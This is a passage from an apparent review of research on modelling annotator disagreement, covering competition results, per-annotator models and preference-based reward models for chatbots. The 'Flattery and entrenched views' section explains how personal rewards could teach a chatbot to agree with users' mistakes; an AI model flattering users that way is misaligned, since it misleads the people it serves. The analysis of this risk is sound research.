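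| System | Average rank for distributions | Average rank for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 2.75 | 2 |
| twinhter | 3 | 3.25 |
| McMaster | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| BoN Appetit | 4.75 | 5 |
| Most frequent label or distribution | 7.25 | 4.75 |

Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL and Ignatev and colleagues' DeMeVa both receive an annotator's past labels in a prompt. *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, by Nguyen and Dang, describes the third system, a BERT model that receives one text paired with one annotator for each judgement. McMaster used annotators' demographic details, and BoN Appetit combined repeated answers from a large language model.

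The top three systems all predicted individual labels first and derived the distributions from them. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding how annotators behave improves predictions in general. This evidence is weak because the systems also differed in size, training and input.

The systems also derived their distributions differently. For irony and paraphrases, Sorensen and Choi averaged the probabilities that Opt-ICL gave for each annotator. For the other two datasets, they averaged these probabilities with the shares from counting Opt-ICL's single guess for each annotator, because this scored better on the development data. To predict individuals' answers, they submitted the most probable label. On the ordered scales, they instead submitted the median of the predicted distribution, which has the lowest expected distance from the person's answer. Ignatev and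 colleagues asked their model for one answer per annotator and counted the answers, a method that turns ten 40% probabilities into a share of 0.

The irony results show how far the two targets can diverge.

| System | Distance from recorded shares | Individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | Not submitted |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 31.1% |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 31.9% |
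| BoN Appetit | 0.466 | 41.4% |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 30.0% |
| Most frequent label or distribution | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| LPI-RIT | 0.540 | 32.4% |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.551 | 32.6% |

BoN Appetit and DeMeVa predicted distributions with almost the same error, but BoN Appetit was wrong about individuals much more often. Compared with the baseline, BoN Appetit was better at predicting distributions but about ten percentage points worse at predicting individuals' judgements. DeMeVa tied for second place on individuals and sixth on distributions. Counting guesses may partly explain its lower rank on distributions, although Opt-ICL and DeMeVa also used different language models.

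Every system above the baseline in the table did significantly better than it on distributions, but only Opt-ICL did so on individuals. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made individuals hard to predict. The choice of measure probably contributed too. Annotators called fewer than a third of the replies ironic. If a model learns that one person has a 45% chance of seeing irony where most people have a 30% chance, its best guess for that person is still "not ironic". Knowing this doesn't lower the error rate, but averaging the probabilities across annotators would better predict the share who see irony.

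PromotionGo used no information about annotators and tied with Opt-ICL for first place at predicting distributions. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), in *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a multilingual model on the text of each exchange and its soft label. They enlarged the training data, mainly by translating every exchange into all nine languages, and averaged the predictions of five models trained on different parts of the data. With neither step, the distance was 0.451. The best of the many versions they scored reached 0.392, better than Opt-ICL's result, but choosing the best score afterwards overstates a method's performance.

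They also trained the model directly on Manhattan distance, the competition's measure, which beat cross-entropy by 0.034. But with about five annotators per exchange, a model can score better on Manhattan distance by ignoring small minorities, so some of the improvement may come from suiting the measure rather than from describing the population better. Ignatev and colleagues raise a related problem with the paraphrase data. Four annotators choose from eleven points, so most of the recorded shares are zero, and a smoother prediction can score badly even if it is closer to what a larger panel would say.

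The ranking changed on the two small datasets, whose test sets have only 50 items each. On the VariErr data, twinhter had an individual error of 12.4%, compared with 27.0% for Opt-ICL. The annotators of both datasets had written explanations of their labels, and Leonardelli and colleagues say that all three leading systems used these explanations. An explanation would reveal much about the label a system has to predict, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for irony.

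Training a model to predict both the soft label and individual annotators' labels did not guarantee good results on either. The system in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), based on an earlier model called DisCo, predicted the annotator's label, the item's soft label, and the annotator's own distribution of labels over all items. The system in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, 2025) had one output for the soft label and another for the individual label. On irony, both systems did worse than the baseline on both targets. Sarumi also compared five models that use annotator information and found that their ranking changed with the measure. No single approach was best on all four datasets.

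### Separate output layers and predicted distributions

Competition entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of modelling individuals. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) reports a more controlled test on data from the previous competition. It compares an ordinary BERT model with a version that has a separate output layer for each annotator, and derives a predicted soft label from the outputs. The table gives the cross-entropy between the predicted and recorded shares, where lower is better.

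| Task | Annotators | Ordinary model | One output layer per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 6 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 3 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 8 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 0.61 | 1.28 |

The ordinary model predicted the shares better on all four tasks. The gap was largest for offensive tweets, which also had the sparsest data. Each annotator had labelled between 1 and 1,988 tweets, and 91% of annotators were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. Many output layers therefore had little or no training data, as with the unpooled estimates based on one or two labels.

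All three annotators labelled every Arabic tweet, so sparse labels don't explain the result on that dataset. The annotators also described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, so the data seemed well suited to modelling individuals. But there were only 657 training tweets, compared with tens of thousands in the experiments where separate output layers had worked well. Vitsakis and colleagues also suspect that the annotators' losses pulled the shared encoder in conflicting directions. The total loss stayed fairly steady during training, while the losses for individual annotators fluctuated widely.

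Vitsakis and colleagues nevertheless prefer the model with separate output layers, because decision makers can use it to give more weight to minority views, whereas a predicted share doesn't show whose views it contains. This works only if the individual predictions are accurate. Otherwise, a forum that tried to amplify a minority's views could amplify the model's mistakes. Vitsakis and colleagues trained the model on individual labels but stopped training when it did best on soft labels, and they didn't report how accurately it predicted each individual's judgements.

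### Five broad relations or seventeen narrow ones

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) scored models on both targets, all built on the same small language model. The task was to identify an unstated relation between two passages, such as cause or contrast. Annotators chose a connecting word or phrase, such as "because", to fit between the passages. Each item has about ten labels, and the 164 annotators gave an average of 448 labels each.

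These labels often differ for good reason. In one passage from a novel, a man lowers a window. In the next sentence, heavy rain is falling and he shows annoyance at having no umbrella. One annotator read the relation between the two sentences as a concession, because the man opened the window despite the rain. Another read it as two things happening at the same time.

Yung and colleagues sorted the answers into 5 broad relations or 17 narrower ones, and trained separate models for each version.

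| Training target | Distance from shares (5 relations) | Distance from shares (17) | Individual accuracy (5) | Individual accuracy (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.57 | 1.13 | 44% | 28% |
| Soft label | 0.55 | 0.88 | 46% | 29% |
| Individual labels, with annotator embeddings | 0.37 | 1.19 | 84% | 44% |

With 17 relations, the model with annotator embeddings was the best at predicting individuals and the worst at predicting shares, slightly worse even than the model trained on majority labels. It did worst on shares even though it had an advantage over the other models, because it received the identities of the ten people who had labelled each test item and averaged its predictions for them.

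The number of labels per relation may explain part of the reversal. An annotator's 448 labels average about 90 per relation with 5 relations but only 26 with 17, and rare relations have even fewer. A model trained on soft labels can use everyone's answers to learn how common a rare relation is.

With five relations, which model predicts the shares best depends on the measure. The model with annotator embeddings was much better on Manhattan distance, but the soft-label model was slightly better on Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.118 against 0.123) and on cross-entropy. The individual accuracy of 84% also needs replication, because people matched only about three-quarters of their own earlier labels in the retest of contentious items described earlier, and the discourse task is known for low agreement. The design with one output layer per annotator did far worse, with individual accuracies of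 34% and 10%.

To find out why the narrower relations were so hard, Yung and colleagues examined 100 items that the same three people had labelled. In 35% of the 300 labels, the annotator agreed with at least one of the others. They attributed another 31% to real ambiguity in the text, 15% to missed cues or sentences that were hard to follow, 11% to errors and 8% to the design of the task. Some annotators chose "no relation" when they found an item difficult. The model learned steady preferences, such as one person's preference for comparisons, but it predicted "no relation" too rarely. Such a habit is hard to learn because the model would also have to predict which items that person finds difficult.

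### Confidence in minority labels

Modelling individuals should be most useful for labels that a majority vote would discard. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, tested whether a model can learn such labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on aggregated labels and DisCo on individual labels, using three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave the recorded label across the rounds of training.

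The ordinary classifier was less confident about posts that annotators disagreed on, and the correlation between its confidence and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. Some methods for cleaning datasets treat low confidence as a sign of a wrong label, so they could remove posts that people had labelled carefully but differently.

DisCo was also less confident about minority labels than majority labels. But on posts for which the ordinary classifier had given the majority label a probability below 50%, DisCo was more confident about the minority labels. One of these posts was "Still better that Nero's poetry", which most of its annotators had called offensive. Anand and colleagues conclude that DisCo learns useful information that aggregation throws away, and that the majority label was probably wrong in cases like this.

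This reversal is weaker evidence of individual modelling than it seems. Two of the datasets have only two labels, so a classifier that gives the majority label a probability below 50% must give the minority label one above 50%. If DisCo had ignored the annotators and made the same predictions as the ordinary classifier, it would also have been more confident about the minority labels on these posts. The result suggests that some majority labels don't fit the text, but it doesn't show that DisCo learned which annotators would dissent.

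A better test is whether DisCo predicts different labels for different annotators of the same post. On the two datasets averaging 64 and 479 labels per annotator, it learned both recorded labels for a noticeable share of the disputed posts, giving each label a probability above 50% for different annotators. For more than half of the disputed posts, though, it learned only one. On the third dataset, with 17 labels per annotator, it learned more than one label for only about 12% of disputed posts. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels per person. Their explanation is consistent with how pooling works, but this dataset also had three possible labels and fewer annotators per post, which may also have contributed.

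All of these confidence scores come from posts in the training data. A model can become confident about a dissenting label by memorising it, so the scores don't show how well DisCo would predict the same person's judgement of a new post.

### People who disagree with the others

The arithmetic of partial pooling suggests that models will predict people with unusual judgements less well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* supports this with a comparison of 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms included recommender methods and networks with one output layer per annotator, but not large language models given past labels in a prompt.

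The study used a regression to relate the error for each annotator to how often the person disagreed with others and what share of the texts the person had left unlabelled. It compared annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm, and allowed for the number of test labels each person had. To compare errors across scales of different lengths, it divided squared errors by the squared range of the scale.

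| Characteristic | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Share of texts left unlabelled | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

In the ten-annotator example, the best prediction that ignores the annotator has an error of 0.24, so an increase of 0.025 is about a tenth of that. The result for disagreement held when the study left out any one family of algorithms, and when it resampled the families of datasets. Yung and colleagues found something similar with their annotator embeddings. With 17 relations, individual accuracy was 25% for annotators who often disagreed with the majority and 44% for those who agreed with it most.

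There are two possible explanations. A dissenter may have a consistent view, like the person who objects to 90% of comments, but the model pulls its predictions for them too far towards the average. Or the dissenter may answer inconsistently, in which case no model could predict their answers well. More labels or less pooling would help only in the first case. The study can't distinguish the two because its measure of disagreement treats careless annotators and principled dissenters the same way.

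More surprisingly, the number of labels had no clear effect. Yung and colleagues also found no difference in accuracy between prolific annotators, who averaged 540 training labels, and the rest, who averaged 93. But when Sorensen and Choi cut the past labels in Opt-ICL's prompts to one, results got worse on both targets in all four datasets, significantly so in seven of the eight comparisons.

These studies measure different things. Sorensen and Choi removed labels and predicted the same people again, so the change in the prompt caused the loss. The other two studies compared different people, and those who label a lot may differ in other ways from those who label little. They may also take on harder items or grow careless. The benefit of extra labels also shrinks quickly. In the pooling example, going from 1 label to 20 lowers the error by 0.025, but going from 93 to 540 lowers it by less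 than 0.002.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* concludes that people who care about privacy probably lose little accuracy by sharing less data. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational, and Opt-ICL's results suggest that this would not hold for someone who shares almost nothing with a system that relies on past labels.

The other conclusion is that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably lower the measured error, but partly by changing what people record. If stricter instructions led all four dissenters to label the comment "not offensive" even though they still found it offensive, a model could predict all ten labels correctly from the text alone, and its individual error would fall to zero.

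## Preference models for training language models

The annotators in earlier sections labelled existing texts, but chatbot developers need judgements of answers that the chatbot has yet to write. They usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which can then score new answers. They again have to decide whether to model the judgements of the whole population, groups or individuals. This decision has wider effects than it does for a comment filter, because developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

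### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two answers, r_a and r_b, into the probability that an annotator prefers a:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

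Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible:

L = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) (summed over the comparisons)

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, so A's score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice, the scores come from a language model that outputs a single number, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

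In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to maximise its average score, minus a penalty based on its KL divergence from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but uses the same formula.

The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is choosing. Training on everyone's comparisons with this loss therefore assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences and that their disagreements are random noise. The loss can't distinguish a population in which 60% of people prefer A from one in which every person chooses A 60% of the time. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) keeps the single set of scores but estimates each annotator's competence on a scale from −1 ("adversarial") to 1 (perfect), where 0 means answering at random. Like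 the latent-truth models, this approach can wrongly rate a person with consistently different tastes as a bad annotator.

### When the majority's favourite has the lower average value

Suppose users value two answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The pooled reward model ranks A first, so the chatbot learns to give A, although B has a much higher average value. Giving each user the answer they prefer would raise the average to 1.

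The comparisons mislead because they don't show that the majority is nearly indifferent while the minority gets nothing from A. They can reflect this difference if people sometimes choose the answer they value less. Suppose each person instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own values multiplied by β, where a higher β means they more reliably pick the answer they value more. If β is 10, members of the majority choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the pooled model ranks B first. Once β exceeds about 16, people choose so reliably that the model ranks A first again.

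### The Borda count

Annotators' identities are an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled choices with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

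Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any one score slightly has no effect on it. This happens only if each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average:

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a beats b) (summed over the other answers b)

Raising r_a always raises the left side, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

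Adding a third answer, C, shows the effect. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first. Nobody prefers C to B, but 60% of users still prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Critics object that it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

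The ranking depends on which answers are compared. If the comparisons included four nearly identical versions of A, and people chose between them at random, each version would have a Borda count of 54% and B would have 52%. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data could determine which answer a chatbot learns to give.

Many developers aggregate the labels for each pair by majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. A beats both B and C, so this seemingly routine data cleaning returns it to first place.

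Annotators can also gain by lying. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable to manipulation.

Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

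The Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if people's values vary independently around each answer's average, and in the same way for every answer. The A and B example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree far more about A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons of this kind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count and has the same problem. Average value is itself a controversial goal, because it requires a common scale for different people's satisfaction and can give great influence to people with extreme preferences.

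Real reward models can't assign every possible combination of scores to answers, so their rankings may not even follow the Borda count. For instance, if a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and three answers differ only in one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward can rank them in that order or in reverse, but can never put the middle one first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) discusses a proof by Ge and colleagues that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank b above a even if every annotator prefers a.

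### Rewards as distributions

To represent disagreement in the population, a reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance of winning is:

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a leads by 1 on average, it wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2.

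Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input didn't include the criterion. When the model was trained on only one kind of comparison, the answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in its predicted scores, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both, they explained only 53%, which correctly indicated that the model lacked information that affected the judgements.

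They then gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of comparison rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points. When the same model ranked answers by their average scores, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from avoiding answers with a wide spread of scores. Avoiding such answers is sensible when some annotators are judging harm, but on matters of taste it would steer a chatbot away from anything that some people dislike.

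*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons alone can't determine these averages and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every average. Neither change affects which answer to a given prompt has the widest spread. But because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the scale could differ between prompts, so a developer couldn't tell which prompts divide people most.

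Fang and colleagues showed that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer solve the problem. The labels record whether the answer's value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% put it above 0, and still 50% above 1, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The extra labels improved results on four datasets, but they came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimated spread partly reflects how machines score answers.

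### Rewards for groups

A distribution can show that people disagree about an answer, but not which people object to it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) instead train a separate reward model for each group. They proved that a single reward serves a group worse the more its preferences differ from other groups' and the smaller its share of the population. They also demonstrated this with film reviews, where a majority of annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A model trained on a single reward for both groups wrote text that was very positive but not concise.

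MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It uses expectation–maximisation, the alternating procedure from the Dawid–Skene model, to fit several reward models to the comparisons. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the score of the group that is worst off:

maximise over chatbots: the minimum over groups u of [average r_u − penalty]

Here r_u is group u's reward, and the penalty again limits how far the chatbot moves from the original model.

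In the example with two answers, and ignoring the penalty, the worst-off group does best when everyone gets A one time in eleven and B the rest of the time. Both groups then get an average value of 0.909. Always giving B would provide 0.9 to the majority and 1 to the minority. Compared with always giving B, the worst-group objective lowers the value for each member of the minority by 0.091, raises it for each member of the majority by 0.009, and lowers the overall average from 0.94 to 0.909. *MPO* (2025) describes a common alternative that combines the groups' rewards using chosen weights. Here, a weighted sum would favour B unless the majority's weight exceeded 91%.

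A worst-group objective also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores are not. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it could change which group looks worst off. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead minimises the largest regret, where regret is how far a group falls short of the best result it could have had. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change its regret, although groups whose scores spread over a wider range would still count for more.

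Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that a limited number of two-way comparisons per person can't identify the hidden preference types, even with infinitely many people, but that rankings of three or more answers can. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, the other half ranks them C, B, A, and each person makes one comparison, every pair splits 50 to 50, as if everyone had chosen at random. Full rankings would reveal the two types.

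### Rewards for individuals

Personal reward models represent each user with a few numbers and share the rest of the model between users. This has the same purpose as partial pooling. Three such methods differ mainly in what the numbers mean:

| Method | What represents a user | How it scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | A list of numbers inferred from the user's comparisons | A network combines this list with the answer |
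| PAL | An ideal point built from a few shared prototypes | By the distance between the answer and the ideal point |
| LoRe | Weights on a few shared reward functions | By the weighted sum of those functions |

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL, which uses an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a list of numbers representing that user. A new user therefore needs to supply some comparisons, but the model doesn't need retraining.

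Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe PAL and adapt the method that recommender systems use for films. Their reward for user i is:

r_i(answer) = w_i1 R_1(answer) + w_i2 R_2(answer) + …

All users share the functions R_1, R_2 and so on, but each user has their own weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the first function rewards brevity and the second rewards detail. A brief answer scores 3 on the first and 0 on the second, and a detailed answer scores 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would choose the brief answer 92% of the time, and a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would choose it 14% of the time. For a new user, the system only has to learn the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward model. But because no weight can be negative, the model can't represent someone who dislikes a quality unless another function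 rewards its absence.

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted users' preferences better than earlier methods, including for new users. They argue that methods such as VPL need a lot of data from each person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, add that VPL needs a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator, and a fixed number of comparisons from each new user. VPL can also collapse, meaning that the list it infers contains no useful information about the user.

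Kalra and colleagues' alternative learns shared directions of preference from anonymous comparisons, by finding the main ways in which chosen options differ from rejected ones. Anonymous data can't show which of these preferences occur together in the same person, so the method has to learn this from a new user's own comparisons. It was tested on simulated driving and robotics tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

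It is also hard to tell whether users like the personalised answers. People whose choices are in an old dataset aren't available to judge new answers, so researchers often use language models as judges. Bose and colleagues warn that developers typically train such judges to apply one ranking for everybody, which would undervalue answers written for people with minority tastes.

### Distortion and overlapping groups

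Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, introduced a measure of how much value users lose when a developer learns from comparisons instead of from users' actual values:

distortion = (best average value from any fixed mix of answers) / (average value the method achieves)

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. In the example with two answers, the best fixed choice is to give everyone B, so a method that gives everyone A has a distortion of 0.94/0.6, or 1.57. Giving each user their preferred answer has a distortion of 0.94, because a personalised system can do better than any fixed mix.

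Gölz and colleagues use the worst case over all possible populations to compare methods. For large β, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about β. With the penalty for leaving the original model replaced by a strict limit, it can grow exponentially with β or have no upper bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, has a worst-case distortion of:

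(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. No method can guarantee a lower value if each user makes only one comparison. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices contain less information about how strongly people feel. If everyone in the example always picks their favourite, Nash learning also gives everyone A.

Results can be good on average for the population but poor for a group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once. This is hard because groups overlap. A person can be young, a parent and a coffee expert at the same time, but can receive only one answer. If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning separately on each. Training separately on each combination of characteristics would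 leave very little data for most of them, since six yes-or-no characteristics create up to 64 combinations.

Their method, GLHF, keeps a mix of answers and a weight for every group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes of the groups the user belongs to. It then asks the user for one comparison and uses the result to update those groups. The final system averages the policies from every round of training. With enough data, each group's distortion relative to the best fixed mix for that group is at most the value given by the formula above. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

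Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated answer ratings |
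|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups clearly helped, because the same algorithm did much worse without that information. But on the coffee data, picking at random came close to GLHF. The two methods that ignored groups raised the population's average but left several groups worse off than random choice did. Picking at random did much worse in the second test, where two of the six answers were factually wrong.

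Brodkey and colleagues simulated their training comparisons from the ratings, assuming that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, and included some whose preferences differed from the average. Gains would probably be smaller for groups where knowing that someone is a member does little to predict what they like. GLHF's distortion for a group approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite that the system is allowed to serve.

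### What to ask, and whom

These limits come partly from asking people only to pick one of two answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people each accepted more than one answer. For example, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, depending on whether the question means Malaya or the larger federation. A system that keeps only the preferred answer would discard the other. The 79% doesn't show that acceptance followed cultural lines, though, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent judgements at that rate would give about 80%.

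A forced choice can also conceal why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50/50 split has at least three possible explanations:

- each person wavers and chooses at random
- half the people firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other
- everyone would rather not choose, but the form requires it

These call for different responses, since personalisation helps only in the second case. Anonymous forced choices can't tell the three apart, however many a developer collects. An option to abstain identifies the third case, and asking the same people twice measures lasting disagreement. If D_diff is the chance that two different people disagree and D_same is the chance that one person's two answers differ, then:

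lasting disagreement = 2 × (D_diff − D_same)

This value ranges from 0 to 1. In the earlier retest of offensive-language labels, the two rates were about 32% and 26%, which gives 0.12. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so lasting disagreement will look larger than it is if people remember their first answer.

Repeated comparisons can also reveal how strongly people feel. If β is 10 in the example with two answers, a member of the majority chooses A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of log(0.73/0.27)/10, or 0.1. Averaging these differences over everyone correctly shows that B is better by 0.34. Aiyer and Shao (2026) proved in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that halving the smallest gap in average value that a ranking must detect adds only a roughly fixed number of comparisons per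 person and task. With the simplest method, halving the gap requires about four times as many comparisons. They assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Even a few repetitions would be a change from current practice. An early dataset from the chatbot ranking site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Developers also have to decide whose feedback to pay for. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to predict most people's choices and can afford human labels for only some of them. The predictions are less accurate for some people than others. Their method estimates how much each human label would improve the data, then gives extra weight to people whom the predictions represent poorly and to any group the developer names as a priority. With their main experiment's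 settings, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for a person whose data scores 0.7 for accuracy as for one whose data scores 0.9.

Collecting human labels for 20% of comparisons produced 75% to 86% of the improvement that would come from replacing every predicted label with a true one. However, the experiment used simulated personas, and the "human" labels came from an existing synthetic dataset. The method also relies on other language models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. If all the models make the same stereotyped predictions about a group, the method may collect no labels from its members.

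### Flattery and entrenched views

A model that learns each person's preferences may learn that some people prefer praise to criticism, or answers that confirm what they already believe. Suppose a LoRe-style model has one function that rewards agreement with the user and another that rewards accuracy, and for one user it weights them 0.7 and 0.3. An answer that agrees with this user's mistake scores 0.7 and one that corrects it scores 0.3, so training a language model on this reward would teach it to flatter them.

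Pooling people's preferences gives some protection against one-sided answers, because the Borda count tends to favour answers that few people object to. Personal rewards remove this protection. They may also reinforce themselves, since a user who sees only agreeable answers can't choose anything else. The problem doesn't show up in prediction accuracy, because a reward model that scores flattery highly for users who like it predicts their choices correctly.

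Defenders of personalisation can reply that pooled models also produce flattery. If most annotators prefer agreeable answers, a pooled model learns to give them to everybody, including people who want to be corrected. A personal model could serve those people better, but it would not help users who choose flattery and are worse off for it.

Developers could also require every answer to pass a shared test of accuracy, and let personal rewards decide only between the answers that pass. The user in the example would then get the correction, perhaps in a gentler tone. This works for facts that someone can check, but it helps much less with contested political and moral questions, where entrenchment is a greater worry and people disagree about what the shared test should be.

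Developers could also change the feedback, by asking users a week later whether an answer had helped or asking them directly how much they want to be challenged. Another option is to keep showing users alternatives to the answers the system favours. In one version of GLHF, each comparison pairs an answer that the current system favours with one drawn at random from the rest. Brodkey and colleagues use this to learn from fewer comparisons, but in a personal system it would give users a regular chance to show that they had changed their minds. However, users would sometimes see answers the system expects them to dislike.

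## Deciding whose judgement counts

A forum has to either remove a comment for everyone or leave it up for everyone. Even if a model correctly predicts all ten annotators' judgements, the forum gets only a tally of four votes to six. Someone still has to choose the rule that turns the tally into a decision, and a simple majority vote would produce the majority label again.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator of a moderation system choose whose predicted judgements decide. Their method has five steps:

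1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any new comment.
2. Have the operator describe a jury, usually of twelve, by giving seats to annotators with particular characteristics.
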